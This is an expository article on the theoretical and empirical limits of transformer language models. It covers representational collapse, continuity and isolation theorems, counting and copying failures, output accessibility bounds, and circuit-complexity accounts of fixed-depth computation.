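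If all the tokens are identical and position enters only through the attention scores, as in RoPE, attention averages identical values and returns that value whatever the weights are. A string of 10 ones and a string of 10,000 would therefore produce exactly the same final vector, without any assumption about distance. In a real prompt, the final vector can depend on the string's length only because of other tokens, such as a start marker or a question.

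Causal language models can learn some information about token position even without positional encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, and a small classifier could estimate a token's position from its vector. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model in effect counts the tokens before each position, since a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. If position $i$ spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of $1/i$. That weight differs by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001, which would explain why the classifier's estimates became less precise further into the sequence.

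Barbero and colleagues looked for the collapse inside Gemma 7B by asking it how many ones a string contained and comparing its final vectors for strings that differed by a single 1. At about 50 ones, the difference was already close to the limit of the number format. The vectors converged more slowly when random digits came before the final 1. In a similar test, where they asked the model to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Long runs of one token therefore seem to be the worst case.

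### Asking Gemini for the odd digit out

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. They asked it for the last digit of a string of 1s ending in a single 0, or the first digit of a string of 1s starting with a single 0. The correct answer was always 0. Gemini did considerably better on the first digit. From about 300 digits, it began to answer 1 when asked for the last digit.

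A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped a lot. The hint could not have helped if the string's internal states had lost all trace of the 0, so at these lengths the model still had the information but did not use it without the hint. Replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros also helped, possibly because half the digits were then zeros, so an average of the whole string no longer pointed so strongly to 1.

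Strictly speaking, the collapse theorem does not cover this test, because it applies to strings that differ by an extra copy of a digit. The two strings here have the same length, but one ends in 0 and the other in 1. Pasten and colleagues' theorem fits better because the question came after the digits, so both prompts ended in the same token.

Gemini 1.5 is long out of date, but the broader problem persisted in newer models. In July 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. The tests did not show the cause, which could as easily be training as attention.

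To explain why the first digit was easier, Barbero and colleagues count the routes by which a token can influence the answer. At each layer, information can stay where it is or move to a later position, but never to an earlier one. Leaving aside constants for normalisation, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \;\leq\; C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n} \;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

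The left side measures how much the final vector $y_n$ responds to a small change in the initial vector $v_i$ of token $i$. On the right, $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight for the route's step through layer $\ell$, plus 1 if the route stays in place. With 100 tokens, the first token has 100 routes to the end through two layers and about 4 trillion through ten, while the last token has one in both cases. Barbero and colleagues call the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from research on networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph.

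The explanation is suggestive but incomplete. An upper bound can only prove that a token has little influence. The number of routes also matters less than their weight, and the last token's single route can have a large weight because it includes the direct path through every layer.

### Small changes to a long prompt

The theorem of Pasten and colleagues does not require positional information to fade. Write $T(\alpha)$ for the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token after the input $\alpha$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for any two inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the same length $n$ with the same last token,

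$$\frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \neq \beta_i\}}{n} \leq \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert T(\alpha) - T(\beta) \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

Changing a small enough share of the tokens, at most $\delta$, barely changes the output. Pasten and colleagues call this continuity. The value of $\delta$ depends on the model but not on the length of the input. If $\delta$ were 0.1%, changing one token would barely change the output for any prompt of 1,000 tokens or more.

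The main condition is that the positional encoding is bounded, meaning that its vectors stay within some fixed size at every position. RoPE meets this condition, but the four-layer parity network whose position vectors grow as the tenth power of the position violates it, as does Chiang and Cholak's trick of multiplying attention scores by $\log n$. Layer normalisation is allowed if its stabilising constant is positive.

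The proof starts from the fact that bounded inputs give bounded attention scores. Let $R$ be the ratio between the largest and smallest weights that attention can give two tokens. If a share $\delta$ of the tokens has changed, those tokens together receive at most

$$\frac{\delta R}{\delta R + (1 - \delta)}$$

of the attention. If scores differ by at most 5, $R$ is about 148. A 1% change could then attract up to 60% of the attention, but a 0.01% change could attract no more than 1.5%. With a small enough $\delta$, the average at the last position hardly moves.

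Hahn's $1/n$ bound works in a similar way, but it covers networks in which every position attends to the whole input. In a language model, early positions attend to only a few tokens, so changing the first token can completely alter the second and third positions, which later layers then use. Pasten and colleagues handle this by allowing the early positions to differ. Suppose 10 tokens in a million have changed, and we allow the first 10,000 positions to differ. Every later position attends to at least 10,000 tokens, of which at most 10 (0.1%) have changed. So after one layer, all but about 1% of positions are still nearly the same in both inputs, and the argument can be repeated for the next layer.

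But the share of altered positions in this example rose from 0.001% to about 1% in a single layer. To keep the final share small, the proof requires a much smaller share at the start, because the limit is roughly squared for each layer further back. For at most 1% of positions to differ after a layer, no more than about 0.01% may differ before it, and about 0.000001% one layer earlier. With dozens of layers, no prompt could be long enough for the guarantee to apply. The real threshold may be much higher than the proof's, but only experiments can show where it is.

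### Why no model can learn both the zeros and the squares

Continuity has a surprising consequence for sequences that go on forever. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns a sequence if, from some length onwards, it always gives the correct next symbol a higher probability than any other symbol, by a fixed margin. Consider the sequence of all zeros and the sequence that has a 1 at every square number:

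$$0000000000000000\ldots \qquad\qquad 1001000010000001\ldots$$

The second sequence has 10 ones in its first 100 positions, 100 in its first 10,000 and 1,000 in its first million, so the share of positions where the two sequences differ falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% and keeps falling.

Suppose a model has learned the all-zero sequence, so that after a long run of zeros it predicts another 0 with some fixed margin. The other sequence also ends in 0 just before each square. Once its share of ones has dropped below the model's $\delta$, continuity implies that the model's prediction just before a square is nearly the same as after a run of zeros. The model therefore predicts 0 at every square from then on, where the correct symbol is 1, so it has not learned the other sequence.

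A model can learn either sequence on its own, because its positional encoding can store any single sequence, but no model with a bounded encoding can learn both. The same is true of any two of the all-zero sequence, the squares, the powers of 2 and the primes. Pasten and colleagues call this isolation. Every sequence a model has learned is surrounded by a region in which the model can learn no other sequence, except those that differ from it in only finitely many places. A long enough stretch of a learned sequence is also an overwhelming string, which means that short additions after it no longer change the output.

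Isolation is more useful to a tester than most impossibility results because it identifies where the errors will be. A model that predicts 0 everywhere is right on 99.9% of the first million positions of the squares sequence, so a random sample of positions would make it look excellent. Checking only the squares would show that it gets every one wrong.

Any finite set of periodic sequences is learnable, but no single model with a bounded encoding can learn all periodic sequences, because a sequence with a 1 only at every $k$th position gets arbitrarily close to all zeros as $k$ grows. Pasten and colleagues gave several open models ten repetitions of such a pattern and asked them to continue it for 505 steps. Most continued patterns with periods up to about 10 correctly, but failed beyond some longer period that varied by model. Two small Gemma models showed no such limit in the range tested.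 Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, handled longer periods when the prompt contained more repetitions. These failures match the prediction, but a model that lost count of a long run of zeros would fail in the same way.

The one way a model can avoid choosing between sequences is to let its margin over the wrong answer shrink towards zero. Chiang and Cholak's parity network without layer normalisation does this.

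### Tests with zeros and Python code

Pasten and colleagues tested whether continuity matters at ordinary input lengths by giving language models an instruction to complete a sequence with 0s and 1s, followed by 190 zeros. They then changed randomly chosen zeros to ones, but never the last zero, and made 100 variants for each number of changes. With one changed digit, every model still continued with 0 in all 100 variants. With nine changed digits, nearly all the models still did. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, was among the more responsive to the changes.

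This fits the theorem, but it isn't evidence of a failure. After 189 zeros and a stray 1, another 0 is a sensible guess that most people would make. The test shows that the output is stable under small changes, but not whether it stays the same when it should change.

When Pasten and colleagues used the $\log n$ scaling in the attention layers, the models' next token changed much more often. This also agrees with the theory, because the scaling removes one of the theorem's conditions. But a model that responds more to stray digits is not necessarily more accurate.

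Their second experiment used questions that have correct answers. They took 100 Python functions and made a faulty copy of each by changing a single token, for instance by replacing "=" with "for". The prompt contained two solved examples, then the function, and asked for a 1 if the code would compile without syntax errors and a 0 if not. A correct model would give different answers for the two versions.

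| Model | Result on pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | changed its answer in none |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | changed its answer in 21% |
| o3-mini and o4-mini (OpenAI) | failed in at least 20% |

The last two models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better than the others. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models changed their answers more often. On functions of fewer than 100 tokens, models trained to follow instructions still failed on more than 15% of pairs, and models without that training failed on more than 80%.

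These are clear invariance failures on a task people actually give to language models, and someone could exploit them to get faulty code past an automated check. It is much less certain that continuity causes them. Phi-4 could simply tend to give one particular answer to this prompt, regardless of the code's length. The theorem also applies to models of all sizes, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones do better, except that their thresholds may differ. A cleaner test would keep the error the same and add increasing amounts of correct code around it. If dilution is responsible, failures should increase steadily with the padding.

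### Do models lose the beginning or the end?

Gemini 1.5 had more trouble with the last digit than with the first. The opposite seemed to happen in the test with 190 zeros, where Pasten and colleagues found that changes near the end affected the next token most, changes in the middle less, and changes at the start hardly at all.

The theorems themselves do not conflict. Continuity treats all positions alike except the last, and over-squashing gives only an upper bound. To see what the architecture does before training, we can use a formula from Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. With random weights, each position attends about equally to itself and to everything before it. For two layers and 100 tokens, the shares of influence on the final vector are as follows, where the right-hand column assumes that the direct path carries half of each vector:

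| Token | Attention only | With the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 50th | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 99th | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 100th | 0.01% | 25.5% |

Attention alone gives early tokens much more influence than later ones, because early tokens feed into every later position. The direct path restores the last token's influence but does almost nothing for the tokens just before it. Chowdhury found the same pattern in an untrained 24-layer network, with or without RoPE.

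This calculation matches the Gemini result. The question followed the digits, so the last digit was not the prompt's last token and lay in the region where influence is weakest. But it makes the result from Pasten and colleagues more puzzling. They never changed the last token, so by this calculation their late changes should have had the least effect.

Training must therefore move influence towards the end. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that a positional encoding which favours recent tokens does this, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes how such encodings partly offset the advantage of early positions. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and found that in ordinary text of 256 tokens, the first and the most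 recent tokens usually had more influence than those in between. They say they have not linked this pattern to errors on actual tasks.

A U-shaped pattern could fit both experiments, except that changes early in the string of zeros had almost no effect. This may be because most of the advantage of being early goes to a token that never changes. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B directs almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt to the marker at the start of the text. They argue that this keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the network without the marker. By limiting that spread, the marker should protect a model against instability failures, but it could also make the model more likely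 to miss a single token that changes the correct answer.

The simpler explanation is that the two tests used different tasks. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini for the first digit, so an attention head could attend to it. Pasten and colleagues asked only for a continuation, and a 1 from 180 digits earlier does little to predict the next digit. A model may still retain information about an early digit and be correct not to use it.

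This probably accounts for most of the disagreement about early symbols, but not for Gemini's trouble with late ones. Barbero and colleagues tried putting the question before the digits, which should have solved the problem if its only cause were the distance between the last digit and the answer. The wording made some difference, but Gemini still failed once the string was long enough. Settling the matter would require moving a single 0 through every position of the same string and asking the same model each time which digit is there, sometimes with the question before the string and sometimes after.

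## At what size do counting and long copying break down?

Most of the proofs so far guarantee a failure only at an unknown or impossibly large size. A tester would rather have a formula that takes a model's dimensions and gives the size at which errors begin, and two papers come close to offering one. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) relates counting to the number of distinct tokens and the model's width, which is the length $d$ of its vectors. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many different texts a model can produce.

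### Counting with an average

Suppose a model has to say how often the last token of a list occurs in that list. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly, its output is the average of the tokens' vectors. Take four possible tokens and vectors with four entries:

$$a = (1,0,0,0), \quad b = (0,1,0,0), \quad c = (0,0,1,0), \quad d = (0,0,0,1)$$

For the list a a b a c a b d, the average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). Each entry is one token's share of the list. Multiplying by the length, 8, gives the counts 4, 2, 1 and 1.

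A transformer cannot get the length of its input from an average alone, because a a b and a a b a a b have the same average. Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer therefore cannot count if it has no positional encoding and every position can attend to every other. A start marker would solve the problem, because the length can be calculated from the marker's share of the average.

A fifth token, e, must overlap with the others because four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles. Let e = (½, ½, ½, ½). The list a a b c e e e e then adds up to (4, 3, 3, 2), and the first entry gives four a's when there are only two. The network can still correct this. The entries add up to 12, but the list has 8 tokens. Each e adds 2 to that sum and every other token adds 1, so there must be four e's. Together they add 2 to every entry, and subtracting that gives the right counts.

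With a sixth token, f = (½, ½, −½, −½), no correction is possible, because e + f = a + b. The lists e f a and a b a have the same average, length and last token, but a occurs once in the first and twice in the second. A network that relies on this average must miscount a in one of them. Other vectors would avoid this exact tie, but as lists grow, different counts produce closer averages, and rounding eventually makes them equal.

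Yehudai and colleagues prove that reading counts off single entries always works if the model's width, $d$, is at least the number of distinct tokens, $m$. If $m$ is at least $2d$, some pair of unit-length token vectors must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$, however the model is trained. At a width of 4,096, this minimum is 0.011, so 46 copies of one token in the pair shift the count read off for the other by more than 0.5. This suggests testing inputs that contain many copies of one token, then a few copies of the token whose vector overlaps with it most. A tester could look up the worst pairs in an open model.

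### Other ways to count

A head can also count by attending only to tokens that match the last one. If $c$ tokens match, each gets a weight of $1/c$, and the small network after attention has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. This works even when there are far more tokens than dimensions, but large counts are hard to tell apart because their weights are so close. The weights for counts of 2 and 3 differ by 0.17, while those for 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001. The attention scores also have to grow with $\log n$ to keep the other tokens from interfering.

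This small network seems to need fewer units than Yehudai and colleagues state. They say the number must grow in proportion to the length of the list, $n$. But the units build the curve $1/x$ out of straight segments, and around a count of 10,000, one segment stays within half a count of the curve for about 200 successive counts. The number of segments therefore only has to grow with $\sqrt{n}$, and about a thousand would be enough for a million tokens. Numerical precision would probably limit the network before the number of units did.

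Finding how often the most frequent token occurs is harder, because the model must track every count at once. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width times the number of heads times the bits per number must grow in proportion to $m$ or $n$, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses a list in two halves, each without repeats. The highest count is 2 if some token occurs in both halves and 1 otherwise, so the layer has to carry information about every token in the first half. The natural test is a long list of different words in which one may occur twice.

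The proof does not extend to deeper networks. For those, Yehudai and colleagues show that the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input must grow with $m^{1/d}$, where $m$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the width. In Llama 3.2 1B, with $m = 128{,}256$ and $d = 2{,}048$, that factor is only 1.006, so the requirement barely constrains a real model.

### Models trained across the threshold

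To test whether trained models reach the threshold, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on lists of 50 to 200 tokens, using between 16 and 512 distinct tokens. The task was to count how often each token occurred. Accuracy was good with few distinct tokens but fell steadily as their number grew, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider models could handle more distinct tokens before accuracy fell. Extra layers and heads also delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

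The errors rose gradually, although the abstract describes a sharp transition at $m = d$. The gradual rise fits the worked example, where the sixth token did more damage than the fifth. A tester can use the threshold to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall as lists become more varied, but not the size at which a given model will start to fail.

Length caused a more abrupt failure. Models trained on lists of 50 tokens went badly wrong as soon as the lists got longer, even with the same 32 distinct tokens. These models learned a separate vector for each position, and training had never adjusted the vectors for positions past 50. This problem doesn't depend on width, and it probably explains much of the failure.

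Yehudai and colleagues also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of at most 30 numbers with two, four or eight distinct values. Errors rose with list length, and Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code or synthetic data, did much better than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Eight is far below the width of any of these models, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold matters for them. To find out, a tester would have to keep the list length constant and vary the number of distinct words from a few to several thousand.

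### Why Gemini 1.5 kept answering 100

The best-known counting failure in a large model came from a test with very few distinct tokens. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 four tasks: adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1, counting the ones in a string of ones, counting the ones in a random string with 70% ones, and counting how often a word occurs in a sentence. They asked for the answer alone, a step-by-step solution, or a step-by-step solution after worked examples. Accuracy fell quickly as the inputs got longer.

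By far the most common answer was 100, and for the sums the model was likely to give it whenever there were about 100 or more ones. On the first two tasks, the errors were therefore smaller when the true answer was near 100. On the random strings, the error rose at a length of 100, where the true answer is about 70. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the model was probably making a quick, rough estimate instead of counting, and it seems to have settled on a number that is common in text.

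Representational collapse can explain why a model confuses 100 ones with 101, but not why it would give the same round number for much longer strings. If the model guesses 100, a test with 100 items would make it look accurate, but a test with 83 or 137 items would show that it was guessing.

### Letters the model never receives

Tokenisation is a simpler explanation for many famous counting errors, and it requires no theorem about attention. The tokeniser splits text into tokens that often contain two to four letters each. A model that has to count the r's in "strawberry" may receive "str" as a single token, and it can count the r in that token reliably only if it learned in training that the token contains one.

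Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, separated the two causes. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, and changed the punctuation to control how the tokeniser split them. In one format the letters ran together. In another, quotation marks and commas made every letter a token of its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 1,000 strings:

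| | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Tokenisation made an enormous difference when the model wrote out its steps. When it had to answer at once, separating the letters helped with short strings but hardly at all with long ones, so something other than tokenisation must limit direct answers at 30 to 40 letters. The width threshold can't be the limit either, because there are only two letters to keep apart. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the punctuation added to separate the letters also makes the prompt longer and so dilutes each letter.

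Tokenisation may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's parity error on 11000. Barbero and colleagues note that a tokeniser may not split a string such as 11111 into five tokens. A fair test of an attention theorem should use items that are one token each, such as common short words in a list.

### Counting in newer models

The better models can now count short lists reliably. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 correctly 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion or more. Counting every item in a list does not require telling the items apart, so the task avoids the width problem.

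Longer runs still cause errors. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a test that repeats one letter, separated by commas, and adds one more each time until the model starts to miscount. The reply limit was 8,192 tokens, more than ten times the highest count any model reached before it began to fail, so the best result was below 820. The test measures this threshold directly, and no formula in the theoretical papers would have predicted it.

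Other results suggest that wrong counts often arise late in the network. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 15 common words, most of them single tokens. A simple linear formula, fitted to estimate the list's length from the vectors in layer 63, was right at least 85% of the time at every length but one, where it was right 75% of the time. The model's own answers were right only 0% to 25% of the time at some odd lengths. The count was evidently still present inside the network, so neither averaging nor rounding had erased it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar gap for repeated tokens.

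*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on what the model is counting, even when the prompt and the structure of the list stay the same. Theory also doesn't predict this effect, which would be hard to explain if the limit depended only on length, width and precision.

Results on counting several things at once match the theory most closely. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models counted a single word in a paragraph reliably but did considerably worse with several words. Keeping more counts requires more room, as in the proof about the most frequent token. But models may also overlook words in a long paragraph, which the paper mentions as another cause.

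### Outputs that no prompt can produce

Meyer and colleagues start from the number of prompts a model can tell apart. This count is finite for any given prompt length because the model stores numbers with limited precision. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each distinguishable prompt leads to exactly one output. So when there are more possible outputs than distinguishable prompts, some outputs have no prompt that produces them. Meyer and colleagues call an output accessible if some prompt produces it.

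Suppose the prompt consists of $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each, every entry lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model can't distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$. There are then at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ distinguishable prompts. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens there are $|V|^n$ texts of length $n$, so some are inaccessible as soon as

$$n > m \cdot \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}$$

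The limit grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond it, the share of texts that are accessible shrinks by a factor of $|V|$ with each additional token. Random sampling doesn't remove the limit, because a model can't produce an inaccessible text with a probability above 50%.

Pythia-160M, a small open model, has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and Meyer and colleagues measured $r$ as 63.6. With $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}024$, the formula gives a limit of about 835 tokens per prompt vector. To find the real limit, they used a method called cramming, in which they kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the prompt vectors directly until the model reproduced a chosen text or failed to. The number of tokens it could reproduce rose almost exactly linearly with the number of prompt vectors, and success dropped sharply for longer texts. They report a slope of about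 90 tokens per vector for Pythia-160M, roughly a ninth of the bound. Across seven models, the bound was 8 to 20 times too high, and more careful estimates of the space the vectors occupy reduced this to between 5 and 11 times.

This is unusually close for a theorem about transformers. But an attacker who can only type text can't use arbitrary vectors as a prompt. Each typed token selects one of 50,304 vectors, so $m$ tokens can select at most as many outputs as there are $m$-token texts. That is just enough for copying, where the prompt already contains the whole text, so the formula doesn't predict where copying fails.

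Meyer and colleagues have a second theorem that does apply to copying. Under this theorem, a model can produce only finitely many texts, however long the prompts are. It needs a stronger assumption, that the model can't distinguish long prompts whose overall mix of vectors is nearly the same. An alternative version assumes that duplicating or deleting a small enough share of the tokens makes no difference, which resembles the continuity of Pasten and colleagues. With the values for Pythia-160M, the length at which the second theorem guarantees a text that no prompt can produce is a number with more than 4,000 digits, so the theorem can't explain failures at any length seen in practice.

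Meyer and colleagues did not check this second bound numerically, but they trained several language models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed between models, then fell abruptly. They interpret this drop as a sign that outputs become inaccessible. But the bound is so far from these lengths that the models more likely failed because they had not been trained to copy longer strings.

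### Copying text that repeats itself

In tests on current models, repetition seems to predict copying errors better than length alone. To copy a text, a model can match the last few tokens it wrote to the same tokens in the original, then write the token that came next. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the same five-letter sequence almost never occurs twice, so this method nearly always finds the right place. In a string such as 101010…, the same short sequences recur throughout, so the last few tokens match many places.

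In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped each symbol with some small probability. The more blocks remained intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly. On binary strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues also had models convert measurements into a Python list, and the models made errors even on the data from regular waves, which repeat. Training Qwen3-8B specifically on copying binary strings did not remove the failures.

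A regular pattern with a rare flip is close to an ideal test input for copying, because it can be generated at any length and the correct output is the input itself. Someone could also gain from the error, for example if an agent copies a long series of settings or readings and drops the one that differs from the rest.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models copied random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter, either stopping too early or going on far too long. It also proves that some transformers must fail in this way. The cause is again rounding. Software can compute attention by adding up one term per token, and if all the terms are equal, the rounded sum eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, for example, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. After that, another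 copy of the letter has no effect in that layer, and after enough copies it has no effect on the output. So if the model correctly writes the last letter of the run, it must then write the same letter again instead of stopping.

The proof shows that failures begin at a length of at most about $D \cdot 2^p$ tokens for a model with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers, plus an allowance for the distance over which position still affects attention. Making the model wider doesn't raise this limit. For 32 layers and 16-bit numbers, the limit is about 2 million tokens, so failures at a few thousand tokens would need another cause or much faster saturation. The theorem doesn't cover RoPE, which most current models use, although Guo and colleagues saw small models with RoPE fail on long runs too. They also show that a two-layer transformer with a different positional encoding can copy every string up to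 a chosen length, so copying repeated text is not impossible for transformers in general.

Copying lists of numbers breaks down at lengths that none of these formulas predicts. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that one version of Qwen3-30B perfectly copied every list of up to 256 numbers, 14% of lists of 257 to 512 numbers, and none that were longer. A constant risk of error per number can't produce this pattern, because a risk high enough to spoil 86% of the lists of 257 to 512 numbers would also have spoiled more than half of those with around 200.

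In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers into code perfectly in every run, but no model copied 300 or 500 perfectly in any run. Several models that did well at 100 numbers reproduced none of the 500 in more than half of their runs. A model that lost its place would still get many numbers right, so these models probably stopped copying and wrote something else, such as a shortened list or code to generate the data.

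## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

Counting and copying are hard because the model has to keep many things apart. A chain of steps is hard for another reason, which is that each step needs the result of the one before. Take four lines of code:

```
a = 4
b = a
c = b
d = c
```

To find the value of `d`, we have to go back to `c`, then `b`, then `a`. A transformer computes all positions in a layer at the same time, using only vectors from the layer below, so no position can use another position's result from the same layer. If each layer took one step along the chain, a model with 32 layers could follow 32 steps.

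A transformer can often follow a chain faster than one step per layer. In the first layer, it can find the line that each line copies from. In the second, it can use the result for `c` to link `d` directly to `b`. The reach doubles with each further layer, so ten layers could cover 512 steps. Some chains need even fewer layers. Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity in only two, by counting the 1s instead of flipping a tally at each one.

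A fixed number of layers is therefore a serious limit only for chains without a good enough shortcut, and proving that a chain has none is hard.

### Six accounts of what transformers can do

Theorists have studied this question by comparing transformers with simpler models of computation. Altabaa and colleagues set out six such accounts, along with the sensitivity theory of what transformers learn. Each account classifies tasks as easy or hard, but what the labels mean depends on whether the account gives an upper or a lower bound on what transformers can compute. With an upper bound, no transformer can do the hard tasks, and the easy ones may be impossible too. A lower bound guarantees only that, for each easy task, some transformer can do it, so transformers may also be able to do the hard tasks.

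**Star-free languages** are sets of strings defined by the order of their symbols, without counting in cycles. Checking whether an a comes before the first b fits this definition, but checking parity doesn't, because it requires counting in twos. Transformers with hard attention in which each position sees only earlier ones recognise exactly the star-free languages. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that soft attention can imitate most forms of hard attention, so for real models the star-free languages are closer to a lower bound on what they can recognise.

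The next two accounts come from the theory of circuits, networks of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better comparison than grammars or automata because a transformer also works in parallel through a fixed number of stages. **AC⁰** contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of levels, if each gate may have any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$. Adding two binary numbers is in AC⁰. There is a carry into a given place if both numbers have a 1 at some lower place and at least one of them has a 1 at every place in between. A circuit can check all places at once, so a carry across a thousand digits takes no more levels than a carry across two. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the input bits are 1, is outside AC⁰. Hard-attention transformers can solve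 only problems in AC⁰.

**TC⁰** adds gates that test whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. One such gate can compute majority, and parity also becomes easy. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps is still hard if a standard conjecture holds. Soft-attention transformers can't compute anything outside TC⁰, because threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions in a weighted average with a fixed number of levels. This bound assumes that precision grows with $\log n$. Altabaa and colleagues cite a theorem that soft attention with fixed precision can do no more than AC⁰, which would mean that no real model could compute majority for inputs of every length. As with the rounding of averages, this matters only when the input is long compared with what the number format can represent.

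**C-RASP** is a small programming language that moves information only by counting how many positions so far have some property. A program can check brackets of a single type by counting the opening and closing ones. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. Every C-RASP program translates into a soft-attention transformer, with one evenly spread attention head per count, so these transformers can compute at least everything that C-RASP can. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do the look-up that an induction head does, which is to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. They also describe look-up tasks, with a size parameter $m$, for which a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$, while one soft-attention head needs a width proportional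 to $m$. At $m = 20$ these are about 52,000 and 20, ignoring constant factors.

**Massively parallel computation (MPC)** divides the input among many machines, each with far too little memory to hold all of it. In each round, the machines compute whatever they like from their own data and then exchange a limited amount of it. A task is easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough. Tracking a million swaps among five objects is easy, since a thousand machines can each combine a thousand swaps into one rearrangement and another machine can combine the results. Deciding whether a network of links connects two points is hard, again if a conjecture holds. MPC gives both upper and lower bounds on what transformers can compute, because the number of layers a transformer needs is roughly proportional to the number of rounds. But a machine's memory can grow with the input, and its computation is unlimited.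 A model of fixed size has neither advantage, so the fact that a task is easy in MPC is only weak evidence that the model can do it.

BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) is a model of computation that splits the input in two at an arbitrary point and limits the information that passes from the first part to the second. Only a short summary of the first part can pass, plus a few tokens from it that an attention function selects. A task is easy if the same limits are enough for inputs of every length. A seven-bit summary can record the arrangement of five objects, since only 120 arrangements are possible. Majority is hard because the summary has to contain a count, which takes about 20 bits for a million symbols and more for longer strings. BAPO is meant to model the limited bandwidth that large language models are suspected to have, but no theorem connects it to transformers.

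These accounts conflict on three tasks that look like chains of steps: tracking swaps among five objects, following a fixed number of look-ups, and matching brackets of two types, such as ( and [, nested to any depth.

| | Relation to transformers | Swaps | Look-ups | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | exact for one kind of hard attention | hard | easy | hard |
| AC⁰ | above hard attention | hard | easy | hard |
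| TC⁰ | above soft attention | hard if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | easy | easy |
| C-RASP | below soft attention | hard | hard | hard |
| MPC | above and below, if width can grow | easy | easy | easy |
| BAPO | none proved | easy | easy | hard |

Only this table's entry for swaps under TC⁰ is useful to someone who wants a guarantee that a real model will fail, because the other hard labels concern hard attention, are lower bounds, or have no proved relation to transformers.

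### Tracking swaps among five objects

Swapping the first two places and then the second and third turns A B C D E into B C A D E. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. Because the order of the swaps matters, a network can't solve the task by counting how often each swap occurs.

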